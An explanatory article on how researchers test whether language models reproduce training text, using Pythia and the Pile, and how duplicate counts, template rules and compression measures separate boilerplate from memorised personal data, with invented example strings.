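# Memorisation or pattern completion: how to tell whether text reproduced by a language model contains personal data or only boilerplate

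## Extraction tests, Pythia and the questions a reproduced string raises

In research on language models, memorisation means that a model reproduces text from its training data. The reproduced text is sometimes a private person's phone number or a line from a medical record. More often it is a software licence, a web page footer or a column of rising numbers, and a model could have continued some of that without having trained on it. A count of reproduced strings combines all of these. Such counts are also used outside research. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* that litigants now frequently cite papers on memorisation, sometimes for claims that the evidence can't support.

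Researchers have developed several ways to sort reproduced strings and have tried many of them on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. All of these methods start from the same simple test.

### How a model continues a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words that a tokeniser has converted to numbers. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname or a phone number breaks into several. Given a run of tokens, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that came next in the training text. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that a model that predicted these tokens perfectly would have memorised what follows every prefix in its training set.

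To produce text from the probabilities, the user needs a rule for choosing each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt then gives the same output every time, which is convenient for testing. Sampling instead draws the next token at random according to the probabilities.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of n tokens it is

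perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all earlier tokens) )

A text's perplexity is 2 if a model gives every token a probability of one half, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand. Memorised text tends to have low perplexity, but so do predictable sequences such as "1, 2, 3, 4, 5", and no single threshold separates the two.

### The 32-token test

Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, call a string k-extractable if it appears in the training data and the model generates it when prompted with the k tokens that precede it there. Their toy example is the sentence "Their email address is me@alice.com". If the prompt "Their email address" makes the model produce the rest, the string is 3-extractable. For their measurements, they set k to 32, required the next 32 tokens to match and used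 greedy decoding.

Suppose the training data contains an allotment society's minutes, which include the sentence "Anyone who needs a key to the tool shed should ring the treasurer, Tamsin Orrell, on 555-0142 before the end of the month." The tester takes a 64-token stretch of the minutes and splits it just after "should ring the" into a 32-token prefix and a 32-token continuation. The tester gives the model the prefix, lets it generate 32 tokens greedily, and compares them with the continuation position by position. If all 32 match, the string is 32-extractable. If every token matches except one in the phone number, the string scores 31/32, or about 0.97, and does not count as extractable.

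Biderman and colleagues call that fraction of matching positions the memorisation score. Two of their made-up examples show how little the score depends on content. In one, the true continuation of "The patient name is" is "Jane Doe and she lives in the United States", and the model writes "John Doe and he lives in the United Kingdom". The score is 0.7, although the first name, the pronoun and the country are wrong, because most of the matching tokens belong to the sentence's grammar. In the other, the model reproduces most of the right words about a tax fraud trial but turns the sentence into a question. This shifts every later word out of position and lowers the score to 0.3. Neither string would count as extractable, because that requires a perfect score.

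This definition tightens an earlier one from Carlini and colleagues, who called a string extractable if at least one prefix, whether or not it came from the training data, makes the string the model's most likely continuation. They also used k differently. They called an extractable string "k-eidetic" if it appears in at most k training documents, so a small k means the string is rare, whereas k in the newer paper is the length of the prompt.

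Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) say in *Pythia*, the paper that introduced the models, that they chose 32 tokens "largely arbitrarily", because trying every reasonable pair of lengths would have taken about as much computation as retraining all the models. It seems that a longer length would have made little difference. When they plotted the memorisation scores of the largest model, they found a sharp spike at exactly 1, which they take to mean that a typical extractable string runs well past the 32nd token.

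Greedy decoding is a more serious limitation. Several recent papers argue that the greedy test misses a great deal. One of them, *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), gives the example of a passage from *The Great Gatsby* that a model reproduces under sampling but not under greedy decoding. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token at each step, so it can miss a continuation that has a high probability overall if another token is more probable at just one step. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that the model has not memorised a string.

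### Pythia and the Pile

EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models, built Pythia for experiments of this sort. The suite covers eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained each size twice, once on the Pile and once on a deduplicated copy, and gave the data in the same order to every model trained on the same version. It saved 154 snapshots of each model during training, called checkpoints, with one at the start, ten in the first 512 steps and then one every thousand steps. A later extension, PolyPythias, adds 45 training runs, with nine random seeds for each of five sizes, according to EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* model card.

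The Pile, introduced in *The Pile* (2021), is an 800-gigabyte collection of mostly English text. *Datasheet for the Pile* (2022) lists its components, which include a sample of crawled web pages, biomedical articles and abstracts from PubMed, code scraped from GitHub, Wikipedia, film subtitles, and the emails that investigators recovered from the servers of the energy company Enron. The collection therefore contains both personal data and boilerplate. The Enron emails are correspondence between real people, and the GitHub code has so many licence headers that "copyright" is among that component's characteristic words in a topic analysis of the Pile.

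Extraction rates vary with the kind of text tested. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) compares Pythia models on different parts of the Pile and reports the highest rates on GitHub code, lower rates on the Enron emails and the lowest on Wikipedia. A high overall rate may therefore reflect code more than emails.

Anyone can look up whether a suspicious string is in Pythia's training data, whereas with most commercial models an outsider can only search the web and guess. A researcher can also count how often the string occurs, find the training step that included it, and compare the checkpoints before and after that step. Pythia has therefore remained the usual test bed, even though its models are small and old by 2026 standards. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (September 2026) still draws its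 examples from Pythia's extractable strings and their duplicate counts.

A string can be in the Pile without being in Pythia's training data. The full Pile comes to 334 billion tokens under Pythia's tokeniser, but training stopped at about 300 billion, so roughly a tenth of the standard version was never used. Biderman and colleagues urge researchers to get exact counts from the data loaders they published with the models. The deduplicated Pile holds only 207 billion tokens, so training went through it about one and a half times, and a string that occurs once in the files may have been used twice.

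Deduplication also leaves some repeated text in the dataset. EleutherAI discarded documents that were near copies of other documents, but this does not remove a licence paragraph that appears at the top of thousands of different source files. *Don't Forget!* readily finds extractable strings whose continuation occurs more than five times in the deduplicated Pile.

### The released list

Biderman and colleagues ran the 32-token test across the whole training set and published the strings that passed. The 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 1.62% of the about 146 million training sequences, or roughly 2.4 million strings. The models trained on deduplicated data reproduced slightly fewer.

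*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes this list as containing all 32-extractable samples from the Pile, and sorts them into recitation of much-duplicated text, reconstruction from templates, and recollection of the rest. The list is complete only for the positions that Biderman and colleagues tested. Each training sequence is 2,049 tokens long, and to save compute they tested only the first 64, or about 3% of the text, so they did not test phone numbers that appeared halfway through a sequence.

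The paper opens with the danger of models memorising personal information, and its threat model involves an engineer who wants to keep a few harmful strings out of a finished model. But it states that the researchers did not look at the content of the training data at any point. They wanted to know whether a small or partly trained model can be used to predict which strings a large one will reproduce, and for that purpose a reproduced software licence counts the same as a reproduced medical diagnosis. The 1.62% therefore does not measure how much personal data leaked.

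### Four questions about one string

A string on the list invites at least four separate questions:

1. Is the string in the training data?
2. Would the model produce it without having trained on it?
3. Does it contain personal data?
4. Would disclosing it be sensitive in its setting?

For Pythia, searching the training files shows whether a string is present, at least as an exact copy. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) say that a model "completes" a string when it produces the right continuation. They call a completed string "extractable" only if someone has also proved that it is in the training set.

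A model that reproduces a string from its training data might have produced it even without training on that string. Liu and colleagues trained a model, collected 50-token strings that it completed, deleted every exact copy of them from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many had near copies that the deletion missed, and others were patterns or counting sequences that any competent model could continue. When the researchers also deleted looser matches, the figure fell to about 1%. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats the experiment with a different model, OLMo-2-1B, and reports that many of the documents the model completed were licences and other boilerplate.

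Cooper and colleagues object to one reading of the 40%, arguing that a model trained on a near copy of a string was still trained on its content, so completing the string is memorisation. They prefer to compare training text with similar text that the model cannot have been trained on. They gave OLMo 2 32B 50 tokens from each of a set of Wikipedia passages, some from before its training cutoff and some from after, and checked whether it reproduced what followed. With 10-token continuations, it reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 1.84% on the unseen ones, so predictable text accounted for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token continuations, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

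The 32-token test lies between those two lengths, which is mildly reassuring for prose but less so for the Pythia list as a whole, because a model can continue unseen tables of numbers and repetitive code much more easily than an unseen encyclopaedia article. Prashanth and colleagues point out that a model can reproduce a sequence perfectly even if the sequence never appeared in training. The most direct way to check whether a model has memorised a string is to compare it with a model trained without that string. The gap between the two is called counterfactual memorisation.

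Whether a string contains personal data does not depend on how a model produced it. A name joined to a diagnosis is information about an identifiable person whether it appears on paper, in a database or in a model's output.

Sensitivity depends on where the information appears and who receives it. Carlini and colleagues borrow the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that people share information in a setting with its own expectations, and that moving it to another setting can violate them even if the information was never secret. For example, a plumber's phone number is personal data even when the plumber advertises it on their own website, but including the same number in a list of people who attend an addiction clinic is a serious disclosure.

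### Two axes

The table below treats these questions separately, because discussions of memorisation often conflate them by assuming that memorised text is dangerous and that text the model could have worked out is harmless. All the strings are invented, and the arrow marks where the prefix ends and the continuation begins.

| | Harmless in its setting | Sensitive in its setting |
|---|---|---|
| **The model needs to have trained on the string** | A licence paragraph: "You may copy the Marrowby Toolkit → provided that this notice stays with every copy." An unusual quotation: "The ferryman said that a kettle → was the only honest clock in the parish." | A private phone number: "Tamsin Orrell, ex-directory, home number → 555-0142" |
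| **The model could continue it anyway** | A run of numbers: "item 41, item 42, item 43, → item 44, item 45" | An email address that follows from a name: "Night staff at the refuge: Ines Calloway, ines.calloway@example.org; Odalys Wrenfield, → odalys.wrenfield@example.org" |

A model can produce the second email address by applying the first address's pattern to the second name, so a correct output is poor evidence that it memorised anything. But the output is still a working address for someone whose employer has good reason not to publish it, and a method that discards every predictable string would discard it too.

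The quotation leads to the opposite error. It is so odd that a model could hardly produce it by chance, so it is strong evidence of memorisation, but disclosing it would hurt no one. A method that selects only for rare, surprising text would group it with the phone number.

The two sensitive strings also need different remedies. Deleting Tamsin Orrell's number from the training data should stop the model from producing it, provided no other copy survives. The model can build Odalys Wrenfield's address from the prompt, so deleting it from the training data may have no effect, and a developer would have to filter the output instead.

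The licence's classification is less certain than the table suggests, because whether it counts as memorised depends on how much text the comparison removes from the training data. If a developer removed one copy and left thousands, the model would still reproduce the licence, so by that standard it did not need the string. If the developer removed every copy, the model would probably fail to reproduce it. Much of the disagreement between Liu and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues is about how much text to remove.

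### Sorting GPT-2's output by hand

The first large attempt to sort reproduced strings by content predates Pythia. Carlini and colleagues studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on public web pages without releasing the training set. They generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each, using three methods, and ranked them with six measures meant to pick out text that GPT-2 predicted suspiciously well. They then took 100 samples from the top of each of the 18 resulting rankings, 1,800 in total.

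One of four authors then looked at each sample and searched the web for exact matches, and OpenAI checked the samples against the real training data. This confirmed 604 samples as memorised, or 33.5%. The authors grouped them by hand, and these are the categories with at least ten samples:

| Category | Samples | Category | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and international news | 109 | Contact information | 32 |
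| Log files and error reports | 79 | Code | 31 |
| Licences, terms of use, copyright notices | 54 | Configuration files | 30 |
| Lists of named items | 54 | Religious texts | 25 |
| Forum or wiki entries | 53 | Pseudonyms | 15 |
| Valid web addresses | 50 | Donald Trump tweets and quotes | 12 |
| Named individuals, outside the news | 46 | Web forms | 11 |
| Promotional content | 45 | Technology news | 11 |
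| Random-looking strings, such as identifiers | 35 | Lists of numbers | 10 |

The counts add up to more than 604 because a sample could belong to several categories. Personal data appears mainly in two categories. Forty-six samples named individuals, and 32 held contact details, 16 for businesses and 16 for private individuals. *Does GPT-2 know your phone number?* (Wallace, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021), a summary for general readers, puts the share of memorised samples with names or contact details at about 13%, including those of companies. Samples with private individuals' contact details make up under 3%.

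These shares describe samples that the researchers picked because they looked suspicious. Several of the ranking measures were also designed to push common text down the list, so neither the 13% nor the 3% applies to GPT-2's ordinary output or to Pythia.

The category totals also depend on judgements that aren't visible in the numbers. The authors left politicians and other people in the news out of the "named individuals" category, so that count reflects a decision about which names are sensitive. They also counted lists of numbers as memorised, including nearly ten samples of integers counting upwards from some starting value. These sequences passed the check because they were in the training data, but GPT-2 could presumably have produced them without having seen them there.

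Carlini and colleagues' best-known example is a person whose name, address, email, phone and fax numbers GPT-2 reproduced together. The person had posted these details online as a contact for a software project, but Carlini and colleagues still treat the case as a privacy violation because the model can produce them in any conversation. Wallace and colleagues describe a case further from memorisation, in which GPT-2 wrote a fictitious chat about transgender rights and attributed it to two real users, whose names it had picked up from leaked private logs. A test for extractable strings would not detect this conversation, because it was in no training document, yet it is arguably worse for those two people than a reproduced phone number.

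Four people could read all 1,800 samples. The list for the largest Pythia model is more than a thousand times as long, so researchers had to write rules that a computer could apply to find out what was in it.

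## Sorting strings by duplicate count, template and compressibility

Prashanth and colleagues wrote three such rules and ran them over the strings that the deduplicated Pythia models had reproduced. The rules need only the text and the training data:

1. Count the copies of the string's 32-token continuation in the Pile. If there are more than five, the string belongs to recitation.
2. If not, check whether the string repeats itself or counts upwards in a fixed pattern. If it does, it belongs to reconstruction.
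3. Everything left over belongs to recollection.

The names come from everyday ideas about human memory. People recite a prayer after hearing it many times, reconstruct a passage from its general pattern, and sometimes recollect something they came across only once.

The rules don't depend on the model's output, so they also apply to strings that the model fails to reproduce. A string with more than five copies is a "recitation candidate", and it counts as recited only if it also passes the 32-token test. The researchers could therefore study how the candidates that a model reproduces differ from the ones it doesn't.

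### Counting copies

Pythia's training data contains nearly 300 billion overlapping stretches of 32 tokens, far too many to compare with every reproduced string token by token. Prashanth and colleagues instead turned each stretch into a single number, called a hash, and looked for equal numbers. For a stretch with token numbers c1 to c32, the hash is

H = (c1 + c2 × P + c3 × P² + … + c32 × P³¹) mod M

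where P is 60,013, M is 10¹⁸ + 3, and "mod M" means the remainder after dividing by M.

This is a rolling hash, so a program can quickly calculate the hash of each stretch from the hash of the one before it. To keep the numbers small, suppose P is 10, stretches are three tokens long and the text consists of tokens 5, 2, 7 and 4. The first stretch has the hash 5 + 20 + 700 = 725. To get the next hash, the program subtracts the 5, divides by 10 and adds 4 × 100, which gives 472. Calculating the second stretch's hash directly gives the same answer, 2 + 70 + 400 = 472. Two different stretches occasionally share a hash, so the program compares the tokens themselves before it counts a copy.

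The count includes only exact matches, so two stretches that differ by a single token are counted separately. Suppose that 5,000 parish websites carry the same cookie notice, each with its own parish's name in the middle. A 32-token stretch that includes the name has one copy, while a stretch that starts just after the name has 5,000. The same notice is therefore classed as recollection or recitation depending on where the 32 tokens begin.

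### Why the threshold is five

Prashanth and colleagues set the threshold by comparing, for each duplicate count, the perplexities of the strings that the 12-billion-parameter model reproduced with those of the strings it didn't. They measured the difference between the two distributions with KL divergence, which is zero when distributions are identical and grows as they become less alike.

The gap was widest for strings with six copies. It almost vanished among heavily duplicated strings, so perplexity no longer helped predict which of them the model would reproduce. The researchers took the peak to mark a change in the model's behaviour, so they classed strings with six or more copies as recitation.

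They also tried thresholds of 1 and 10 in the prediction test described below, and neither generally did better than 5. This is modest support for 5 as a reasonable cutoff. The change is gradual, though, so a string with five copies probably has more in common with a string with six than with a string with one.

### Finding templates

The template check looks for two patterns. A repeating string repeats one short piece of text, such as "go go go". An incrementing string contains numbers that rise or fall by a constant amount, with fixed text between them.

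To find incrementing strings, the program splits the text at spaces, converts hexadecimal and other non-decimal numbers to decimal, and separates digits from the characters around them, so that "Q3" becomes "Q" and "3". It stops if it finds fewer than three numbers. Otherwise it tries every cycle length up to half the number of pieces, groups the pieces that fall at the same point in each cycle, and checks each group.

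Take the invented string "shelf 12: box 40, shelf 13: box 42, shelf 14: box 44,". It splits into 18 pieces, and a cycle length of six gives these groups:

| Position in the cycle | Pieces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shelf, shelf, shelf | Repeats |
| 2 | 12, 13, 14 | Rises by 1 |
| 3 | three colons | Repeats |
| 4 | box, box, box | Repeats |
| 5 | 40, 42, 44 | Rises by 2 |
| 6 | three commas | Repeats |

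The numbers in the second and fifth groups change by a constant step. The string counts as incrementing because at least one group rises and all the others rise or repeat. A cycle length of five fails because its first group would mix words with numbers. For repeating strings, the program splits the text into single characters and looks for a cycle length at which every group contains only one repeated character.

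Every group has to pass, so the whole string would fail if the last "box" were "tin" or the last number were 45. Days of the week, alphabetical lists and numbers that double each time also fail, although readers could easily continue them. Prashanth and colleagues say they did not intend the two patterns to cover every template.

### Separating code from prose

To compare code with natural language, the researchers also trained DistilBERT, a small language model often used for sorting text, to tell passages of books from code on GitHub. It achieved an F1 score of 0.995 on held-out examples of both. F1 combines the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of each kind of text that it labels correctly.

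Much of the Pile looks like neither a book nor a source file, so good results on those two kinds of text are weak evidence that the classifier works on the rest. To choose cut-offs, the researchers labelled 500 sequences by hand. They treated a classifier score of 0.4 or less as code and 0.525 or more as natural language, which made almost all the labels correct, and left sequences with scores in between unlabelled. "Natural language" describes the upper group only loosely, since the printed examples include a column of rising numbers separated by vertical bars.

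Models reproduced a larger share of the code than of the natural language. This held for all three categories, at every model size and throughout training.

### What the rules found in Pythia

The counts below cover the fully trained models. The researchers left out the 160-million-parameter model, whose results looked so odd that they suspected a bug in the data. The percentages are shares of all the strings each model reproduced.

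| Model | Recitation | Reconstruction | Recollection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 362,550 (88.1%) | 30,430 (7.4%) | 18,468 (4.5%) |
| 410M | 690,726 (85.2%) | 46,076 (5.7%) | 74,238 (9.2%) |
| 1B | 878,456 (85.0%) | 49,253 (4.8%) | 105,163 (10.2%) |
| 1.4B | 887,549 (84.7%) | 49,435 (4.7%) | 111,120 (10.6%) |
| 2.8B | 1,141,180 (84.2%) | 52,416 (3.9%) | 161,620 (11.9%) |
| 6.9B | 1,416,014 (84.3%) | 53,968 (3.2%) | 210,314 (12.5%) |
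| 12B | 1,566,369 (83.7%) | 55,114 (2.9%) | 249,733 (13.3%) |

Recitation is the most common category at every model size, even though these models were trained on the deduplicated Pile. From the smallest model to the largest, recited strings increase about fourfold and recollected strings more than thirteenfold, while reconstructed strings don't even double. It seems that small models can already continue most of the simple templates, and that larger models use their extra capacity mainly to memorise rarer text.

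The percentages for the 12B model in this table differ from the ones in the paper, which do not match the paper's own counts. Prashanth and colleagues give 84.56% for recitation, 4.10% for reconstruction and 11.34% for recollection, both in their first version of June 2024 and in a later one laid out for ICLR 2025, the conference that published the paper. The three counts printed beside those percentages add up to 1,871,216, and dividing each by that total gives 83.7%, 2.9% and 13.3%. Every other row in the paper is correct. The wrong percentages add up to 100, so they may have come from a different set of counts.

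The mistake matters because the paper draws a conclusion from it. The researchers also sorted the strings that the 12B model reproduced at seven points during training, and they report that reconstruction suddenly increased after about 86% of training. They suggest that the model had a "breakthrough" and learned to generalise more complex templates. The printed share does jump, from 3.01% to 4.10%, but the counts do not:

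| Training completed | Reconstructed strings | Added since the previous row | Share of reproduced strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 7,960 | | 4.9% |
| 30% | 15,379 | 7,419 | 4.3% |
| 44% | 23,333 | 7,954 | 4.0% |
| 58% | 31,260 | 7,927 | 3.7% |
| 72% | 38,999 | 7,739 | 3.3% |
| 86% | 47,145 | 8,146 | 3.0% |
| 100% | 55,114 | 7,969 | 2.9% |

The last interval added slightly fewer reconstructed strings than the one before it, and the share kept falling. The steady growth, with no late jump, suggests that the model could continue these templates about as well after a sixth of training as at the end, and that the count rose because the model had seen more of them.

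However, the correction helps the paper's main claim. With the printed percentages, recollection appears to fall from 12.5% in the 6.9B model to 11.3% in the 12B model. With the corrected percentages, it rises with every increase in model size, and it rises or holds steady throughout the 12B model's training.

The total number of reproduced strings in Prashanth and colleagues' table grows by about 195,000 in the second interval of training, 267,000 in the fourth and 368,000 in the sixth, and growth slows only in the seventh. These increases are hard to reconcile with their statement that memorisation grows "sub-linearly", which would mean that each equal stretch of training adds fewer reproduced strings than the last.

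### Testing the scheme by prediction

The researchers needed evidence that their three categories were useful, because strings can be grouped arbitrarily. They reasoned that if the categories reflect real differences, knowing a string's category should help predict whether a model will reproduce it.

They used logistic regression, a simple method that gives each feature of a string a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the sum into a probability:

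p(reproduced) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w1 × feature 1 + w2 × feature 2 + …)))

The features included each string's duplicate count, token frequency, perplexity and compressibility, and whether it followed a template. The researchers also counted looser matches by searching the Pile for strings with a similar meaning and then, among those, for strings whose prompts had nearly the same wording.

They compared three predictors. The first used a single regression for all strings, and the second used a separate regression for each of the three categories. The third also used three regressions, but a search selected the groups, dividing strings by compressibility and then by duplicate count. It served as a control, because any three-way split might help simply by giving the predictor more weights to adjust.

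The handwritten categories gave more accurate and better-calibrated predictions than either alternative, except on recollection candidates, where precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) was low. The model did not reproduce many of the rare strings it was predicted to reproduce.

This exception is serious for privacy research, because Prashanth and colleagues recommend that privacy researchers concentrate on recollection. Part of the trouble is probably that models seldom reproduce rare strings. Suppose a model reproduces one in a thousand, and a predictor catches 90% of those but also flags 2% of the rest. Out of 100,000 strings, it would flag 90 correctly and 1,998 wrongly, a precision of about 4%. A developer could not use such a predictor to find the few strings worth removing.

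The comparison with the searched groups is also weaker than it sounds, because the search could place boundaries only at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of each feature and so may not have tested a boundary at five copies. The handwritten scheme beat this coarse search, but a finer search might have found a better scheme.

The weights partly support the threshold. Extra copies made a recollection candidate more likely to be reproduced but hardly mattered for a recitation candidate. Rare tokens made a recollection candidate less likely to be reproduced.

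Predictable continuations were associated with memorisation in every category. Unpredictable prompts were too, except in reconstruction. The researchers suggest that an unusual prompt leads to only one continuation, like an index entry, while an ordinary prompt can start a common template. They contradict this in their introduction, where they attribute recitation to low-perplexity prompts. They also warn that regression weights can mislead, because regression captures only linear relationships and may give weight to a feature that barely varies.

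### Where the three rules fail

Recollection includes every string that the first two rules do not classify, so it also includes strings they should have caught. Of the paper's four examples of recollected code, one defines a series of processor offsets with Q3 followed by Q4, and another defines numbered functions that differ only in the number. Any programmer would recognise both as templates. The researchers acknowledge that recollected code consists largely of templating patterns that their two rules do not cover.

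Working through the published steps suggests why the template check missed the offsets. The 32 tokens begin in the middle of a longer name, so the first piece is only "OFFSET", while the matching pieces in later cycles contain the whole name. That mismatch makes one group fail, which makes the whole string fail. The numbered functions fail for the same reason. If the window's edge alone can cause this, many other ordinary templates have probably been classed as recollection.

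The two remaining code examples are harder to classify because part of each string follows a pattern and part doesn't, but the scheme allows only one label per string. One is a table of processor instructions, in which the hexadecimal codes increase by one but the instruction names can't be worked out from that pattern. The other lists image files under long identifiers that differ by a character or two, so the model could copy most, but not all, of each identifier from the preceding text.

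The prose examples have a different problem. Three of the four recollected ones are texts that one would expect to find in the Pile many times: a Bible passage, a list of factors that courts weigh in custody cases, and a standard sentence from American appeals rulings. The fourth is an encyclopaedia-style description of a settlement. Prashanth and colleagues considered whether the tokeniser had split common text in an unusual way, but rejected this because recollection candidates with more near-identical matches were no more likely to be reproduced. They suspect that the model has memorised small differences between versions, such as another translation of a verse or other paragraph numbers in a legal text. Even if they are right, most of the reproduced text was boilerplate, and only the exact version was rare.

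The eight recollected examples have duplicate counts of two to five, so the description of recollection as memory after "a single exposure" fits the human analogy better than it fits the printed strings.

Applying the duplicate rule first also hides some templates, because the reconstruction count then covers only those with five copies or fewer. One string classed as recited, with seven copies, is a Biblical list that repeats the same number for one tribe after another, much like a template. The table doesn't show how many of the 1.57 million recited strings a model could continue from their pattern alone.

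The boundary between a pattern and a memory may not be sharp inside the model. Panwar, Weiss and colleagues (*For Better or for Worse, Transformers Seek Patterns for Memorization*, 2025) followed models through repeated passes over their training data and concluded that pattern recognition seems to drive memorisation, much as it drives generalisation. A later scheme based on attention patterns drops recollection as a separate category.

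Whatever the right number of categories, none of these corresponds to personal data. The invented strings below show how the rules would treat some familiar cases:

| String | Copies of the continuation | Category | Personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamsin Orrell's home number in one set of minutes | 1 | Recollection | Yes |
| The same number at the foot of 40 newsletters | 40 | Recitation | Yes |
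| "bed 11: positive, bed 12: positive, bed 13: positive," from a ward list | 1 | Reconstruction | Yes, if the reader knows who was in the beds |
| A cookie notice with one parish's name in it | 1 | Recollection | No |
| A standard licence paragraph | 3,000 | Recitation | No |

Someone who searched only the recollected strings would find the first phone number and miss the second, which is easier to extract. Repetition does not make a phone number harmless. One of the recited examples in the first version of Prashanth and colleagues' paper is a publisher's list of office addresses, with 2,303 copies. Those are business details, but the rule would treat a private address the same way.

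### Compressibility

Compression is a less rigid way to find patterned text, because nobody has to list the possible templates in advance. A compression program saves space by exploiting repetition, so a string that shrinks a great deal is very repetitive.

Prashanth and colleagues used Huffman coding, which gives short codes to frequent symbols and longer codes to rare ones. In the eight-word string "tick tock tick tock tick tock tick boom", "tick" occurs four times and gets the code 0, "tock" occurs three times and gets 10, and "boom" occurs once and gets 11. The string takes 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 2 = 12 bits. Eight different words would take three bits each, or 24 in total.

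Huffman length does not depend on word order, so shuffling the eight words would leave it at 12 bits. It also fails to detect counting sequences, because each number in "41, 42, 43" is a new symbol. The researchers used Huffman length only as a feature in their regressions, not as one of the three rules, because a string can be compressible without having a single obvious continuation.

The zlib library takes account of order because it replaces a repeated passage with an instruction to copy earlier text. It then applies Huffman coding to the result. Carlini and colleagues used zlib on GPT-2's output, comparing each sample's compressed size with its perplexity. This let them filter out text that was easy to predict only because it was repetitive.

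Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, turned it into a measure that they call z-complexity:

z-complexity = compressed length / original length

The string "go " repeated twenty times is 60 bytes long. zlib stores the first few characters and then a single instruction to keep copying from three characters back. With its header and checksum, the compressed string is 14 bytes, which gives a z-complexity of about 0.23. The invented sentence about the ferryman and the kettle has almost no repeated text to copy, so its z-complexity is close to 1. Short strings can even score slightly above 1, because the header and checksum add bytes even when compression saves none.

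### Complex strings that a model saw once

Duan and colleagues wanted to study the strings they considered most dangerous, which were complex ones that appeared only once in a model's training data. They worked mainly with the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model and repeated the experiments on Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training data is also public. For their main experiments, they took strings from deduplicated data and kept only those with a z-complexity above 0.8. In an additional check, they removed any string that shared a run of 30 or more tokens with another training example.

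They gave the model 32 tokens and compared the next 64 it generated with the true continuation by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into the other. An exact match scores 0. An extra word adds only 1 to the distance, but it can sharply lower the memorisation score used by Biderman and colleagues.

Across all the data, the model reproduced simple strings more accurately than complex ones and needed fewer repetitions to learn them. A list of extractable strings will therefore over-represent repetitive text, even if nobody selected for it.

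Duan and colleagues also tested the Pythia model on complex strings from early in its training, every 3,000 steps from step 10,000 to step 43,000. The model reproduced very few of them, but the average distance showed no trend over time, so it did not gradually forget the ones it had memorised. The distance for individual strings both rose and fell, and some strings that the model seemed to have forgotten came back without appearing again in training.

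The researchers call these "latent" memories. To look for them, they picked strings for which the model's output was more than 50 edits from the original at step 10,000 but came within 10 edits at some point during the next 10,000 steps. They then took the model from step 10,000, added a small amount of random noise to all its weights, and recorded its output. They did this 200 times and kept the closest output for each string.

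The noise recovered the latent strings about as well as further training had. It did not recover strings that the model had been trained on but never memorised, or strings that it had not yet been trained on, so the recovery cannot be explained by 200 tries being enough to produce any text. Sampling 200 continuations at each of four temperatures, which control how random the model's choices are, did not recover the latent strings. The model also assigned the latent strings noticeably higher probabilities than the others, so perplexity could flag them without any noise.

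This is good evidence that a string can fail the 32-token test at one checkpoint even though the model has still memorised it. If so, a count from the finished model is too low, and some of the strings it misses may contain personal data.

Duan and colleagues argue that sensitive information is likely to be in complex, rare strings, but they did not check what their strings contained, so it is unclear whether the experiment tested sensitive text. The two examples they print in full are both boilerplate: a blog's disclaimer about product claims and an automated notice that sends Spanish speakers in a technical chat room to another channel.

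The chat notice also gives some reason to doubt that such text appeared only once in training. At later checkpoints the model's answer drifts from the true wording towards another fluent version of the same notice, which suggests that the training data contained other versions. A check for shared runs of 30 tokens would miss those versions if their wording differed often enough. Some of the latent memories may then be memories of a family of similar notices, which would make their return after apparent forgetting easier to explain.

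Compression measures repetition within a string, whereas boilerplate repeats across documents. A licence paragraph has little internal repetition, so it compresses poorly with zlib even if the Pile contains thousands of copies. Conversely, a long ward list in which every line ends in "positive" compresses very well, so a filter at 0.8 would discard it.

### Counting distinct tokens

The type-token ratio, a still simpler measure, is the number of distinct tokens in a string divided by the total number of tokens. A string that repeats one token twenty times scores 1/20, or 0.05, and a string with no repeated tokens scores 1. The developers of Apertus, an open language model from Switzerland, treat strings that score below 0.4 as repetitive.

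If each word, number and comma is one token, the string "item 41, item 42, item 43, item 44," has 12 tokens, six of them distinct ("item", the comma and the four numbers). Its ratio is 0.5, so it passes as varied text although it is an obvious template. With ten items the ratio is 12/30, or exactly 0.4, and it drops below the cut-off only when an eleventh item is added.

The ratio also falls with length in ordinary prose, because words such as "the" and "of" recur. A cut-off that works for 32 tokens may therefore reject good prose at 2,000, so anyone who uses the 0.4 figure needs to check it at their own text length.

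### Redundancy

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Frequency*, asked whether frequency and repetition were the right things to measure. They tested all eight sizes of Pythia on about 10,000 strings from the list that Biderman and colleagues released. They called a string memorised if more than half of the pairs of neighbouring tokens in its true continuation also appeared in the model's output, which is a looser standard than the 32-token test.

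In the 12B model, as the average frequency of a string's tokens rose from the bottom to the top of the scale, the scores of memorised strings fell from 0.80 to 0.71. The scores of the other strings fell from 0.15 to 0.05 and then rose to 0.40. Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequency matters much less once a model has memorised a string.

The grouping method alone could produce some of this result. The score determines which group a string belongs to, so if more frequent tokens raise a string's score from 0.4 to 0.6, the string changes groups and its improvement doesn't appear as a rise within either group.

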